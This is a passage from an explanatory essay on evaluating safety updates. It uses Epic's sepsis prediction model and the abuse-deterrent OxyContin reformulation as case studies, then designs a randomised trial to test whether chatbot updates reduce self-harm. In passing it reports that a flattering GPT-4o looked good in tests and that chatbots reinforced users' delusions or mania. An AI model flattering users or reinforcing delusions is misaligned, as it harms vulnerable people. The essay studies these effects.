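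The second version's scores are unreliable in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis within that hour without one. These patients made up 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases, with the highest share at Michigan. A threshold that catches 60 percent of the remaining cases at Michigan catches only about 42 percent of all sepsis cases there.

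The differences between hospitals were about as large as the difference between versions. The old version's AUC at its best site (0.84) was higher than the new version's at Michigan (0.82). The threshold needed to catch 60 percent of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Michigan would miss many more cases if it copied Emory's setting. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at spotting sepsis that begins before a patient arrives than sepsis that develops during a long, complicated stay. They recommend *local validation*, in which each hospital checks the model on its own patients.

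Even a local check can produce very different results depending on whether it counts patients or individual predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version, without local training, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals in the Boston area. Its AUC was 0.86 when they judged it once per patient, by the highest relevant score, but 0.62 when they judged its scores hour by hour, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

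The per-patient figure makes the model look better than it is partly because patients without sepsis typically went home within five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. It may still suit a hospital that wants a daily list of patients to watch, but a nurse deciding whether to act on an alert needs the hourly figure.

### When an alert changes what happens next

A sepsis alert is supposed to affect what happens to the patient. If staff respond with antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, the records will show a false alarm, even if the antibiotics prevented it.

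Suppose 100 patients in a hospital will develop sepsis. The model flags 60 of them, along with 240 patients who won't. The table shows how accurate the same model would look in three situations.

| After the alert | Recorded sepsis among the 300 flagged | Recorded sepsis among the rest | Alerts that look correct | Cases the model seems to catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees it | 60 | 40 | 20% | 60% |
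| Early treatment prevents half the flagged cases | 30 | 40 | 10% | 43% |
| Staff order more cultures and antibiotics, adding 40 recorded cases | 100 | 40 | 33% | 71% |

In the second row, the alerts have prevented sepsis in 30 people, but the model looks half as reliable. The third row is possible because Sepsis-3 counts cultures and antibiotics as signs of a suspected infection. If an alert leads a doctor to order both for a patient whose kidneys are failing for another reason, that patient may now count as a sepsis case, which makes the model look better although nobody has benefited.

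Wong and colleagues studied the second version while staff saw its alerts and the first version's scores ran in the background, hidden from staff. They acknowledge that this could have inflated the second version's accuracy. The share of patients with recorded sepsis did not change significantly after the switch, which is reassuring but not conclusive, because 30 prevented cases and 30 extra recorded ones would also leave the total unchanged.

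A better safeguard is to run the model silently, storing its scores without showing them to anyone. Dutta and colleagues and Tuttle and colleagues both did this. Their per-patient AUCs with Sepsis-3, 0.89 and 0.86, fall within the range that Wong and colleagues found with live alerts, so the alerts probably didn't distort their result much. Wong and colleagues wanted to test both versions silently, but their hospitals relied on the alerts to care for patients.

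Chatbot companies face the same difficulty when they test software that flags users at risk of suicide. If the chatbot persuades a flagged user to call a friend and the danger passes, a follow-up study could count the flag as a false alarm.

### Faster antibiotics with the first version

Accuracy figures can't show whether patients did better. One randomised study has tested the first version, in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, from August to December 2019. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, randomly assigned 598 patients to standard care or to care in which doctors saw the model's flag and a pharmacist was notified. For patients in standard care, the system recorded the alerts but hid them.

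Patients whose alerts were visible got antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours for the others (p = 0.039). Over the next 28 days, those patients spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the others (p = 0.011). Staff didn't use more antibiotics or fluids overall. So a model that had looked poor at Michigan seems to have helped patients in Cleveland, perhaps because a pharmacist was there to act on the alert. The design can't separate the pharmacist's contribution from the model's.

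Epic's director of nursing informatics, Emily Barey, said of the study that patients "had a shorter length of stay and lived longer" (Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*). That goes further than the results, because neither length of stay (p = 0.124) nor deaths in hospital (p = 0.086) differed significantly on its own, according to Hospital Healthcare Europe's *Pharmacist sepsis notification system improves patient outcomes*. Barey also said the trial had ended early because the approach was working. Trials that stop early for that reason tend to overstate the benefit.

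The study was far too small to show whether the alerts save lives. Dutta and colleagues cite research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4 percent increase in deaths. If the delay causes the increase, treating patients 0.7 hours sooner would lower the death rate by about 3 percent, for example from 10 to 9.7 percent of sepsis patients. A trial would need roughly 150,000 sepsis patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference.

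A pre-post comparison of alerts based on the first version reported a much larger effect, with 44 percent lower odds of dying in hospital from sepsis. Dutta and colleagues doubt this result because the study identified patients from billing codes, and because staff who are paying more attention to sepsis will recognise milder cases.

Suppose a hospital records 1,000 sepsis patients, of whom 150 die. The next year it has the same patients but also records 500 milder cases it would once have overlooked, of whom 10 die. The death rate falls from 15 to 10.7 percent, and the odds of dying fall by about a third, although the alerts haven't saved anyone. For the extra cases alone to produce the full 44 percent fall, the hospital would have to record nearly twice as many sepsis patients as before. The alerts may have helped, but the study can't show how much.

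There appears to be no randomised or before-and-after study of the second version's effect on time to antibiotics, length of stay or deaths. Wong and colleagues say they didn't design their study to measure the model's effect on deaths, and Dutta and colleagues call for research on its clinical impact. Its earlier warnings and smaller share of false alarms make a benefit over the first version plausible, but someone would have to measure that benefit, as with AI Consult's better notes.

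According to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. If those that planned to switch did so in random order, researchers could compare deaths under the two versions among all patients admitted with an infection, whether or not anyone recorded sepsis.

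## The reformulated OxyContin: a safer product and its effect on overdoses

Drug regulators can demand the kind of evidence that is missing for Epic's second version. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did so in 2010, when Purdue Pharma redesigned its opioid painkiller OxyContin to make the tablets harder to abuse.

OxyContin releases oxycodone over about 12 hours, so each tablet holds a large dose, from 10 to 80 milligrams, compared with 2.5 to 10 in Percocet, another oxycodone painkiller. People who crushed a tablet and snorted or injected the powder got the whole dose at once. In August 2010, Purdue replaced the old tablets with ones containing a polymer that makes them hard to crush and turns them into a gel when wet. With effort, people could still break down the new tablets using hot water and the right tools, and they could still swallow several at a time.

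When swallowed whole, the new tablet delivered the drug just as the old one did, so Purdue ran no new trials of pain relief or general safety. The claim that it deterred abuse rested on laboratory tests, in which technicians tried to crush the tablets and extract the drug, and on studies in which recreational opioid users took tampered tablets and rated how much they liked the effect. Like a chatbot's offline evaluations, these tests and studies can show that a product resists a known kind of misuse, but not what people will do instead.

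In April 2013, the FDA let Purdue add an abuse-deterrence claim to OxyContin's label. According to Citeline's *OxyContin’s Abuse-Deterrent Claims Strong, But Stronger Claims Possible*, the agency had also reviewed post-launch data, but the label included only the laboratory and "liking" studies. At the same time, the FDA barred generic manufacturers from copying the original tablets, so the reformulation also protected Purdue from cheaper competitors.

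Before approval, in 2009, the FDA's outside advisers pointed out that the new tablet wouldn't protect people who swallowed too many, and they generally agreed that a study of actual abuse was essential. The FDA therefore required Purdue to study whether the change reduced misuse, addiction, overdose and death "in the community", according to Wolfe's *Reformulated Oxycontin Creating Public Health Problems* (2020), testimony for the consumer group Public Citizen. The results took ten years, and when the FDA's advisers met to discuss them in September 2020, Purdue had carried the claim on its label for seven years.

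### Less snorting, but no proven fall in overdoses

Purdue submitted four post-market studies. The table combines the results in The Hospitalist (2020) with the FDA's conclusions as Wolfe quoted them.

| Data | What the researchers counted | Reported fall | FDA's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66,897 assessments of people with possible drug problems or entering treatment | Snorting or injecting OxyContin in the past 30 days | Up to 52% | Less snorting and injecting, but no compelling evidence of less abuse overall |
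| 308,465 calls to poison centres | Intentional exposure to OxyContin | Up to 28% | May reflect wider trends |
| 63,528 people entering methadone clinics or other treatment | Any abuse of OxyContin | Up to 27% | Mixed and not compelling |
| Insurance claims of 297,836 patients given OxyContin and 659,673 given other opioids | Fatal and non-fatal overdoses | No overall effect | No demonstrated reduction in risk |

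The advisory committee voted 20 to 7, with one abstention, that the new tablets had meaningfully reduced abuse by snorting or injection, though few members rated the evidence better than moderate. Only two members thought the tablets had reduced abuse overall, and only one thought they had reduced overdoses.

FDA reviewers reached a similar conclusion, according to *Reformulated OxyContin Fails to Show Less Abuse 10 Years After FDA Approval* (2021), an article in Public Citizen's newsletter *Worst Pills, Best Pills*. They called the evidence that the new version reduced snorting and injecting "fairly compelling", mainly for people with advanced addictions, but found it unclear whether the change had prevented overdoses or benefited public health overall.

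Most people who abuse prescription opioids swallow them, according to the FDA's *Report on Abuse-Deterrent Opioid Formulations and Access Barriers Under Medicare*, so a large drop in snorting and injecting can leave overall abuse almost unchanged. Suppose 100 people abuse a drug and 30 of them snort or inject it. A new tablet stops 15 of the 30 from doing so, but 10 of those 15 start swallowing the tablets instead. Snorting and injecting have fallen by 50 percent, but overall abuse has fallen by only 5 percent.

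A reformulation can also lead people to switch to a more dangerous method. The maker of another opioid, Opana ER, also reformulated its tablets to deter abuse. People who had snorted the drug began injecting it, which contributed to an HIV outbreak in rural Indiana. A study that counted only snorting would have made the new version look like a success. The FDA saw no sign of a similar shift to injecting with OxyContin.

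The insurance study came closest to measuring the harm people cared about. In *An Evaluation of the Effect of the OxyContin Reformulation*, Beachler, Hall and colleagues (2022) linked insurance claims from July 2008 to September 2015 with the National Death Index, a register of US deaths. They used difference-in-differences to compare patients on OxyContin with patients on long-acting morphine, fentanyl patches or methadone. They report the result as a ratio, where a value above 1 means that the overdose rate changed more favourably with OxyContin than with the other drugs.

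For people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for those with low incomes, the ratio ranged from 0.90 to 1.05, meaning that OxyContin patients did between 11 percent worse and 5 percent better than the comparison group. For people with commercial insurance, it ranged from 1.10 to 1.22, or 9 to 18 percent better. Beachler and colleagues concluded that they had detected no overall effect.

When Beachler and colleagues counted only periods in which a patient took no other opioid, the ratios rose, reaching 1.64 to 1.85 for commercially insured patients. That would mean 39 to 46 percent fewer overdoses than expected from the comparison drugs, though the researchers say only that the results suggest a benefit. The restriction makes some sense, because a tablet can't prevent an overdose on a different drug. But commercially insured patients who take a single opioid are probably at lower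 risk than most, and a benefit that shows up clearly in only one subgroup may be due to chance.

Insurance claims also miss many of the people the new tablets were meant to affect. Someone who bought OxyContin from a dealer never appears in the data as an OxyContin patient, and a patient who switched to heroin may drop out of the OxyContin group before overdosing. The study is therefore fairly good evidence about people taking OxyContin under medical care, but poor evidence about everyone else who abused it.

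### A moving background

Even the fall in snorting is hard to attribute to the tablets. Opioid prescribing in America peaked in 2012, at 260 million prescriptions, and had fallen by 41 percent by 2019. Around the time of the reformulation, the authorities were closing "pill mills", clinics that sold prescriptions to almost anyone, and more treatment centres were opening. With fewer opioids in circulation, people would probably have snorted less OxyContin even if the tablets had not changed.

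Dividing by the number of prescriptions may solve this problem, depending on why prescriptions fell. Suppose the number of people abusing OxyContin falls from 100 to 70 while prescriptions fall from 1,000 to 700. Abuse has dropped by 30 percent in the population but hasn't changed per prescription. The per-prescription figure is fairer if prescriptions fell because doctors became more cautious, but it hides the effect the researchers are looking for if they fell because drug users stopped asking for tablets they couldn't crush. Slides from an FDA workshop listed many possible denominators, including everyone surveyed, everyone who abuses any opioid and the number of tablets dispensed, and raised the question of what to do when they lead to different conclusions.

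The choice of method can make a large difference to the measured fall in abuse. *The effect of an abuse-deterrent opioid formulation (OxyContin) on opioid abuse-related outcomes* (2016), whose authors included Purdue staff, reported that OxyContin abuse fell by 48 percent in poison centre data after adjustment for prescriptions. The required study of poison centre calls found a drop of at most 28 percent. The two analyses covered different periods and made different adjustments, so both figures may be correct, but a company that had to publish only one would have a clear reason to choose the larger.

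The patients taking OxyContin also changed. Committee members suspected that some doctors gave the new version mainly to patients they thought likely to abuse a drug, and that some patients chose other opioids because they could still crush them. The doctors' choices would make the new tablets look worse than they are, because high-risk patients would be the ones taking them, while the patients' choices would make the tablets look better. Nobody knows which effect was larger.

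Treatment centres also join and leave the monitoring systems, which changes the mix of people in the data, much as new users change the mix in a chatbot's data. If snorting is more common in rural areas and several rural centres stop sending data, the recorded rate will fall even if nobody changes their behaviour. Researchers can restrict the analysis to centres that reported throughout, but those centres may not be typical.

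People also don't always know what they took. Green, Griffel and colleagues (2015), in *How did you know you got the right pill?*, investigated why people at treatment centres still reported abusing the old OxyContin long after Purdue had replaced it. A few may have had leftover tablets. Others may have taken a different oxycodone product and called it by the best-known name, in which case the records would understate the fall in OxyContin abuse. A chatbot study that asks people which version they used would probably have the same problem, since many users couldn't name it.

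### The best comparison drug is also the best substitute

Purdue's researchers included other opioids mainly to account for these background changes. If a crackdown on pill mills reduced the abuse of morphine and OxyContin by the same proportion, the extra fall in OxyContin abuse would be due to the new tablets. The comparison drugs in the first three studies included morphine, hydrocodone and ordinary oxycodone.

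A comparison drug should attract the same kinds of users as OxyContin and respond to the same policies. But people who can no longer crush OxyContin are likely to switch to a drug like that. Suppose 100 people abuse OxyContin and 100 abuse morphine, and the new tablets lead 30 of the OxyContin users to switch to morphine.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse OxyContin | 100 | 70 | −30% |
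| Abuse morphine | 100 | 130 | +30% |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 0 |

Relative to morphine, OxyContin abuse has fallen by 46 percent (0.7 divided by 1.3 is 0.54). Without a comparison drug, the fall would be 30 percent. The relative fall is larger because it counts twice each person who switched from OxyContin to morphine, as a fall in OxyContin abuse and as a rise in morphine abuse, even though the same number of people abuse opioids as before.

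*Revisiting the OxyContin reformulation* (Graham, de New and colleagues, 2023) found evidence that the new tablets moved some people to another legal opioid. Researchers can reduce the bias from such switching by choosing a comparison drug that few OxyContin users would want, but such a drug is less likely to have followed the same trend. They can also add up the harm from all the drugs people might switch to, which requires data on illegal drugs too.

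### Heroin deaths after August 2010

Two teams of economists studied the reformulation's effect on overdoses using death records, which cover everyone, whichever product they started with. In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) tested every month as a possible turning point in each national trend and picked the one where separate trends before and after fit the data best. Oxycodone consumption stopped rising in August 2010, the month Purdue changed the tablets, and heroin deaths began to climb in September. The heroin death rate quadrupled over the next four years.

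A change in the same month could still be a coincidence, so Evans and colleagues made two further checks. They first found that none of seven other opioids tracked by the Drug Enforcement Administration began to decline that quarter, which counts against a general crackdown as the cause. They also grouped states by their rates of heroin deaths and oxycodone use before the change. Heroin deaths had followed similar trends in all the groups until 2010. Afterwards they rose everywhere, but most in states above the median on both measures, where people had both a reason to switch to heroin and a nearby supply.

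Deaths from prescription opioids had been rising quickly but levelled off after the reformulation. However, Evans and colleagues found no fall in combined deaths from prescription opioids and heroin, and concluded that "each prevented opioid death was replaced with a heroin death".

In *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) used surveys of OxyContin misuse to compare states. They found that heroin deaths increased most where misuse had been highest before 2010, and concluded that the heroin epidemic was "largely due" to the reformulation. In an earlier draft, they attributed "a substantial share" of the rise to the reformulation and reported less evidence that total opioid deaths had fallen faster in the high-misuse states.

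This pattern would be hard to explain unless many people switched to heroin. Surveys of people entering treatment also suggest they did, which is useful because state death rates alone don't establish whether the people who died of heroin had ever abused OxyContin. It is less certain that heroin deaths replaced "prevented" deaths one for one, because a prevented death is one that was predicted from an earlier trend but didn't happen.

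Suppose prescription opioids kill 15,000 people a year, rising by 1,000 a year, and heroin steadily kills 3,000. After a reformulation, opioid deaths stay at 15,000 and heroin deaths rise by 1,000 a year instead. Four years later there are 22,000 deaths, just as the old trends predicted:

$$15{,}000 + 7{,}000 = 19{,}000 + 3{,}000$$

But the same death records are also consistent with the reformulation having caused or prevented deaths that year. If falling prescriptions would have held prescription-opioid deaths to 17,000 anyway, there would have been only 20,000 deaths in total with the old tablets, so the reformulation caused 2,000 more. If cheaper heroin would have raised heroin deaths to 5,000 anyway, there would have been 24,000 deaths in total with the old tablets, so the reformulation prevented 2,000.

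The prescription opioid deaths that Evans and colleagues counted also include deaths from illegally made fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, because death records don't separate it from fentanyl made by drug companies. Growth in illegal fentanyl would raise the total and could hide a benefit of the new tablets. Evans and colleagues considered this, along with new systems for monitoring prescriptions, and judged that neither could explain why heroin deaths began rising so abruptly in 2010. The FDA was more cautious in its report to Congress. It accepted that some people had switched to heroin and that this may have contributed to overdose deaths, but said it was difficult to draw firm conclusions about any single event in such a complicated epidemic.

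The reformulation's effects may also have worsened over time. Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, followed the states for longer and found that those with more OxyContin misuse before 2010 later had larger increases in deaths involving fentanyl and cocaine. They think the customers who left OxyContin helped illegal drug markets grow. If so, a study that ended after three or four years would have found no net effect, while a longer one would have found harm. The longer-term finding is less certain, though, because fentanyl reached different states at different times for reasons that may have had little to do with OxyContin.

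### What switching does to the sum

Researchers who follow only users of a revised product can record a real improvement while total harm stays the same or rises. Suppose 1,000 people abuse the old tablets and 10 of them die each year. The new tablets lower the annual risk of death to 6 per 1,000, but 300 people switch to heroin, which has a risk of 20 per 1,000. The expected number of deaths each year is then 4.2 among the 700 who stay on the tablets, a rate 40 percent lower than before, and 6 among those who switch. The total is 10.2, slightly more than the original 10.

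If $s$ is the share of people who switch, and $r$ is the risk with each product, the benefit disappears when

$$s = \frac{r_{\text{old}} - r_{\text{new}}}{r_{\text{other}} - r_{\text{new}}} = \frac{10 - 6}{20 - 6} \approx 29\%$$

The result depends heavily on where people go. If the other drug's risk were 12 per 1,000 instead of 20, two thirds of users would have to switch before the benefit disappeared. If it were below 10, the risk with the old tablets, switching could shrink the benefit but never reverse it. (This assumes that the people who switch are no more vulnerable than those who stay, which for heroin is doubtful.)

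Chatbot users can switch products far more easily than OxyContin users could. A person who dislikes an update can open another company's app within a minute, and GPT-4o stayed available through the developer interface after OpenAI had withdrawn it from ChatGPT. So a study that compares ChatGPT with a rival after an update could count the same person twice, as with OxyContin and morphine. If vulnerable users leave ChatGPT for the rival, recorded harms fall for ChatGPT and rise for the rival, and the comparison exaggerates the update's benefit.

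But chatbot users who leave probably aren't moving to anything like heroin. In Transluce's simulations, even the worst of the newest models reinforced delusions or mania far less often than GPT-4o did. If that is a rough guide to the risk, someone who left an updated ChatGPT for any of those models would still be better off than with GPT-4o. The update could cause net harm mainly if people went back to old models, or switched to companion apps and other products that do worse than GPT-4o did. Some who leave may stop using chatbots altogether, which could be good or bad for them. They wouldn't go through the physical withdrawal that pushes people from one opioid to the next.

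A safety claim can also change who uses a product and how carefully. The FDA's papers for the 2020 meeting included a survey of 320 opioid prescribers. According to Worst Pills, Best Pills, nearly half wrongly believed that abuse-deterrent opioids were less addictive or had been shown to reduce abuse by swallowing, and only a third knew they were just as addictive as other opioids. One committee member worried about "a false sense of security". A parent who reads that a chatbot has become 50 percent safer might similarly stop checking on a teenager who uses it at night, and the total should include any resulting harm.

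The economists' method would be much harder to use for chatbots. Coroners can test for heroin, but they have no comparable test for which chatbot someone had used. Researchers could instead count all suicides and compare regions where the old version had been more or less popular, but they would detect only a large effect. Heroin deaths quadrupled in four years, whereas in a country with 50,000 suicides a year, an update that prevented 100 of them would lower the total by 0.2 percent.

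## A study that could show whether an update reduced harm

A chatbot company can make a much more reliable comparison than one between regions, because it decides which users get an update and when. In a *staged rollout*, it releases the update to some users before others. If it picks the first group at random, the health of the users still waiting is a good estimate of how the first group would have fared on the old version over the same months.

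A study of harm would resemble OpenAI's A/B tests, but it would run for months and track changes in people's health instead of their ratings of the answers.

Randomised trials of chatbots can measure health outcomes. In November 2025, Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth described one to the FDA's outside advisers, a trial of a therapy chatbot called Therabot that his team built. Symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders improved substantially, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The trial tested a new chatbot, so it doesn't show whether an update reduced harm, but much of its method would also work for testing an update.

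### From invitation to analysis

If an update is due on 1 March, the company spends the months before inviting adult users to join a study and asking for permission to link their accounts to hospital and death records. People have to agree before anyone assigns them to a version, because otherwise those who agree in one group may differ from those who agree in the other.

The body that holds the health records then picks a high-risk group, such as everyone a hospital has treated for self-harm or psychosis in the past five years. It finalises the list before 1 March, because the update could affect who qualifies after that. The company never needs to see the list if it randomises everyone who consented.

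A computer assigns each participant to get the update on 1 March or on 1 September. The two groups should be the same size. If only 5 percent of participants got the update in March, the study would need about five times as many cases of self-harm to be as precise. The company keeps the old version running for the September group until they get the update. It also logs which model wrote each answer, because its software may move sensitive conversations to another model.

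The study covers the same six months for both halves, so if a news story in May prompts more people to go to hospital, it should affect both about equally.

The main outcome could be a patient's first hospital visit for deliberate self-injury or self-poisoning. Researchers would count these visits whether or not anyone mentioned a chatbot, so the count wouldn't change if doctors became more likely to ask about chatbots. Counting only first visits keeps a few people with many visits from deciding the result. Visits for suicidal thoughts alone are a poor measure because a better chatbot might increase them by persuading more people to get help.

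Before 1 March, the researchers publish the main outcome, the dates, the method of analysis and any subgroups they plan to examine. This prevents a company from picking a flattering result afterwards. With 20 unrelated outcomes and the usual 5 percent significance level, an update with no effect has a 40 percent chance of producing at least one significant result in its favour.

*Record linkage* means matching a person's entries in different databases. The company sends the record holder each participant's name, date of birth and a code, and sends the researchers the same code with the person's assigned group. The record holder finds the hospital visits and deaths, removes the names and sends the results to the researchers under the code. The researchers can therefore compare the groups without needing anyone's chats or showing the company anyone's medical history. Some matches will fail,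 but if the matching misses 10 percent of visits in both groups, the comparison stays fair and the study only needs about 11 percent more people.

Linkage also keeps people in the study after they leave the chatbot. Suppose each half has 50,000 people, and 2,500 of those on the old version go to hospital for self-harm. On the new version, 2,000 especially vulnerable people dislike the change and quit. Of those, 400 later go to hospital for self-harm, as do 2,000 of the 48,000 who stay. The rate among those who stay is 17 percent lower than in the half on the old version, but the rate among everyone assigned to the new version is only 4 percent lower. The 4 percent figure is the effect of releasing the update. Statisticians call comparing everyone by the version they were assigned, including those who quit, an *intention-to-treat* analysis.

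Where linkage is impossible, researchers can send surveys, but they will lose some of the people they most need to hear from. Patricia Arean, who founded a digital mental health lab at the University of Washington, told the FDA's advisers that analysing missing data is essential in trials of how chatbots work in ordinary conditions. Arean also said payments help keep people involved but carry risks in remote trials, presumably because some people will sign up for the money.

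Researchers should give the survey outside the chatbot. One adviser asked whether researchers had put depression questionnaires inside the chatbots they were testing. If so, people could give more cheerful answers to a warmer version even if their mood hadn't improved.

Researchers also have to respond when a participant reports a plan for suicide, and they should respond the same way in both halves. But the more the research team helps, the less difference the study will find between the versions. During the Therabot trial, staff monitored all messages in near real time and stepped in when needed. That was right for a new therapy, but a trial run that way could miss much of the harm a chatbot does when nobody is monitoring the conversations.

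The last step is to check for bias using a *negative-control outcome*, which is something the update shouldn't affect, such as a broken bone. If people on the new version have 10 percent fewer recorded fractures, the most likely explanation is a fault in the study. Some of them may have disliked the update and withdrawn permission to use their records, for example. A 10 percent fall in self-harm visits would then be suspect too. Sore throats would be a poor control, because people ask chatbots whether to see a doctor about them, and an update could change the answer.

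### How many people it would take

The precision of the result depends mainly on the number of events, such as deaths or hospital visits. If the update multiplies the rate of events by a rate ratio $RR$, and the two halves are equal, then

$$\text{events needed} = \frac{31.4}{(\ln RR)^2}$$

The number 31.4 comes from requiring an 80 percent chance of a significant result at the 5 percent level. To meet that requirement, the true $\ln RR$ has to lie 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 + 0.84). With $D$ events split about evenly between the two groups, the standard error of $\ln RR$ is roughly $2/\sqrt{D}$. Solving for $D$ gives $4 \times 2.8^2/(\ln RR)^2$, which is $31.4/(\ln RR)^2$.

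An illustrative suicide rate for the general population is 15 deaths per 100,000 person-years, where a person-year is one person followed for one year. A study would need about 630 deaths to detect a 20 percent fall from that rate. With a rate of 15 in one half of the study and 12 in the other, the average is 13.5, so 630 deaths would take about 4.7 million person-years. A company with hundreds of millions of users could conceivably run a study that large.

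But a fifth of all users' suicides is far too much to expect a chatbot update to prevent, since most presumably have nothing to do with the chatbot. Suppose the chatbot contributes to 2 percent of them, and the update prevents 65 percent of those. OpenAI announced a 65 percent fall in undesired responses for two of its three areas, and it is generous to assume that deaths would fall equally. Total suicides would then fall by 1.3 percent, and the study would need about 183,000 deaths, or 1.2 billion person-years.

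The study would have to follow all of OpenAI's weekly users for a year, with half on the old version. At these rates, 180,000 of 1.2 billion people would die by suicide each year, and an update that prevented 1.3 percent of those deaths would save about 2,300 lives. That benefit would matter, but no feasible study of deaths among all users could detect it.

| Group and outcome | Yearly rate per 100,000 | Fall | Events needed | Person-years |
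|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users, suicide | 15 | 20% | 630 | 4.7 million |
| All users, suicide | 15 | 1.3% | 183,000 | 1.2 billion |
| High-risk users, suicide | 500 | 6.5% | 6,950 | 1.4 million |
| High-risk users, hospital visit for self-harm | 5,000 | 6.5% | 6,950 | 144,000 |

The third row takes a high-risk group with 500 suicides per 100,000 person-years and assumes that the product contributes to 10 percent of them. If the update again prevents 65 percent of the suicides the product contributes to, total suicides in the group fall by 6.5 percent. The study can be more than 800 times smaller because suicide is more common in this group and the chatbot contributes to a larger share of the deaths. It would still need to follow 2.9 million high-risk people for six months, which is probably not feasible.

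Hospital visits for self-harm are ten times as common, so a study that counted them would need about 287,000 people for six months. The best study would therefore enrol people already at high risk and count self-harm that leads to a hospital visit, while also recording deaths. Self-harm of this kind is itself an injury, so researchers would not need to validate it as a surrogate first.

To enroll even 287,000 participants, the company would have to invite about 2.9 million high-risk people if one in ten agreed to take part, almost certainly in several countries. It could instead spread the study over four updates, with about 72,000 participants for each, and test whether its safety updates reduce self-harm on average.

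All of these rates are illustrative, and the 10 percent contribution matters most because nobody has measured it for any chatbot. If the true contribution is 5 percent, the figure in the last row rises to about 585,000 person-years, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the required study size.

A study of milder outcomes would need fewer people. It could detect a difference of a twentieth of a standard deviation in depression scores if about 12,600 people all answered the survey. But a change that small might make little difference to anyone's life. The FDA's advisers wanted trials of mental health chatbots to go beyond the PHQ-9, a standard nine-question depression scale, and measure how well people function day to day.

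The negative control has to be common too. If one participant in 100 breaks a bone each year, 144,000 person-years would include 1,440 people with fractures, and the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 14 percent or more. That is twice the effect the study is designed to detect, so researchers should combine fractures with appendicitis, kidney stones and other unrelated conditions. They can also check that the two halves had similar numbers of self-harm visits in the year before the update.

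A study of people who have been hospitalized before leaves out those who fall ill for the first time, as most of the Vanderbilt patients with chatbot-related psychosis did. To study first-time cases, researchers would have to choose participants by other signs of risk, such as very long nightly sessions before the update. They would probably need more participants, because a smaller share would become ill.

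### The case against making people wait

If the company believes that an update is safer, it can seem wrong to withhold it from people at risk of suicide. This objection is serious because, if the update works as well as the table assumes, the half on the old version would have about 230 more self-harm visits and about 23 more deaths during the study than if they had received the update in March.

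It is reasonable to delay the update for half the participants because the company doesn't know whether it works. Promising evidence can mislead. The flattering version of GPT-4o looked good in most of OpenAI's tests, and heart specialists had good reasons to expect their drugs to save lives. The participants who wait have agreed to do so, and they keep the version everyone had on 28 February. Users outside the study can all have the update on 1 March. An independent committee can review the results as they come in and stop the study if either half is clearly doing worse.

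This reply fails when the old version has a specific, known danger, such as a flaw that lets users obtain instructions for suicide. In that case, the company should fix it for everyone at once and accept weaker evidence about the effect. Most updates are less clear-cut because they change a model's tone, caution and skill together.

Linking chatbot accounts to psychiatric records also threatens privacy, even if codes replace names, because a leak could reveal that someone had attempted suicide. Keeping chats out of the study and the high-risk list away from the company removes much of that danger, but the sample would still be biased by who agrees to take part. A person who believes that the authorities are watching through the phone will probably refuse, so the results may not apply to some of the people with psychosis whom the update is meant to protect.

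Participants will often work out which version they have, as many people did when GPT-4o disappeared. Knowing the version can affect their answers to a mood survey, but it is less likely to affect whether they arrive at a hospital with an overdose. If someone harms themselves because they miss the old version, the study should count that as an effect of the update. At the end, researchers can ask participants to guess their version to check how well it was concealed.

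People who know they have the old version may get the new one another way, such as through a second account. If a fifth of the half waiting for the update did this, the measured fall would shrink from 6.5 to about 5.3 percent, and the study would need about 223,000 person-years instead of 144,000.

The hardest practical problem is that companies replace models within months. Diana Zuckerman, who heads the National Center for Health Research, a non-profit, told the FDA's advisers that constantly changing systems are nearly impossible to evaluate. One solution is to randomise how soon participants get updates, instead of which model they use. Half get every update on the day of its release, and the other half get each one six months later. The study then tests whether the company's products are getting safer, even if no single version lasts long enough to be studied separately.

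Another solution is to test a feature that stays in use when the model changes. OpenAI could turn ChatGPT's safety summaries on for half of the participants and off for the rest, and keep that assignment through several model changes. Either way, the result may arrive after the tested version is no longer in use, but it would still help show whether the company's safety scores predict anything about health.

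### If the company won't randomise

Some companies will refuse, perhaps because they don't want to be seen experimenting on suicidal people. The best substitute is to release the update region by region, in an order unrelated to risk or demand, and compare how self-harm changes in early and late regions. The high-risk group, the linked records, the published plan and the negative control stay the same.

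Comparing regions is much less precise than comparing individuals. In a hypothetical set of 50 regions, an average of 2.5 percent of high-risk users go to hospital for self-harm in six months, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points between regions. If 25 regions get the update first, the margin of error on the difference between early and late regions is about 0.28 points, however many people live there. That is larger than the 0.16-point effect in the table. Difference-in-differences could shrink the margin considerably, but it would again depend on parallel trends.

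If the company releases the update everywhere on one day, researchers can fall back on an interrupted time series for a fixed group of high-risk users, with similar users of a rival product for comparison. This would still give far better evidence than we have today, if someone started collecting the data well before the release.

### Who could run it or insist on it

Only the company can randomise which users get an update. It also has the log of who used which version and can invite participants. But it could benefit from a favourable result, so someone else should hold the records and do the analysis.

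Outside evaluators could take on that role if a company let them. Two speakers from MIT asked the FDA to require interfaces through which independent researchers could test mental health chatbots with simulated crises. Those interfaces would make offline evaluations easier, but a study of health outcomes needs access to the random assignment and the list of people who consented.

In *Evaluating Use of Large Language Models for Therapy*, presented at the same meeting, Agnew and Ong pointed out that the public doesn't know how often people slip into delusional or harmful use. They suggested that the FDA consider medical device regulation for language models that give mental health information.

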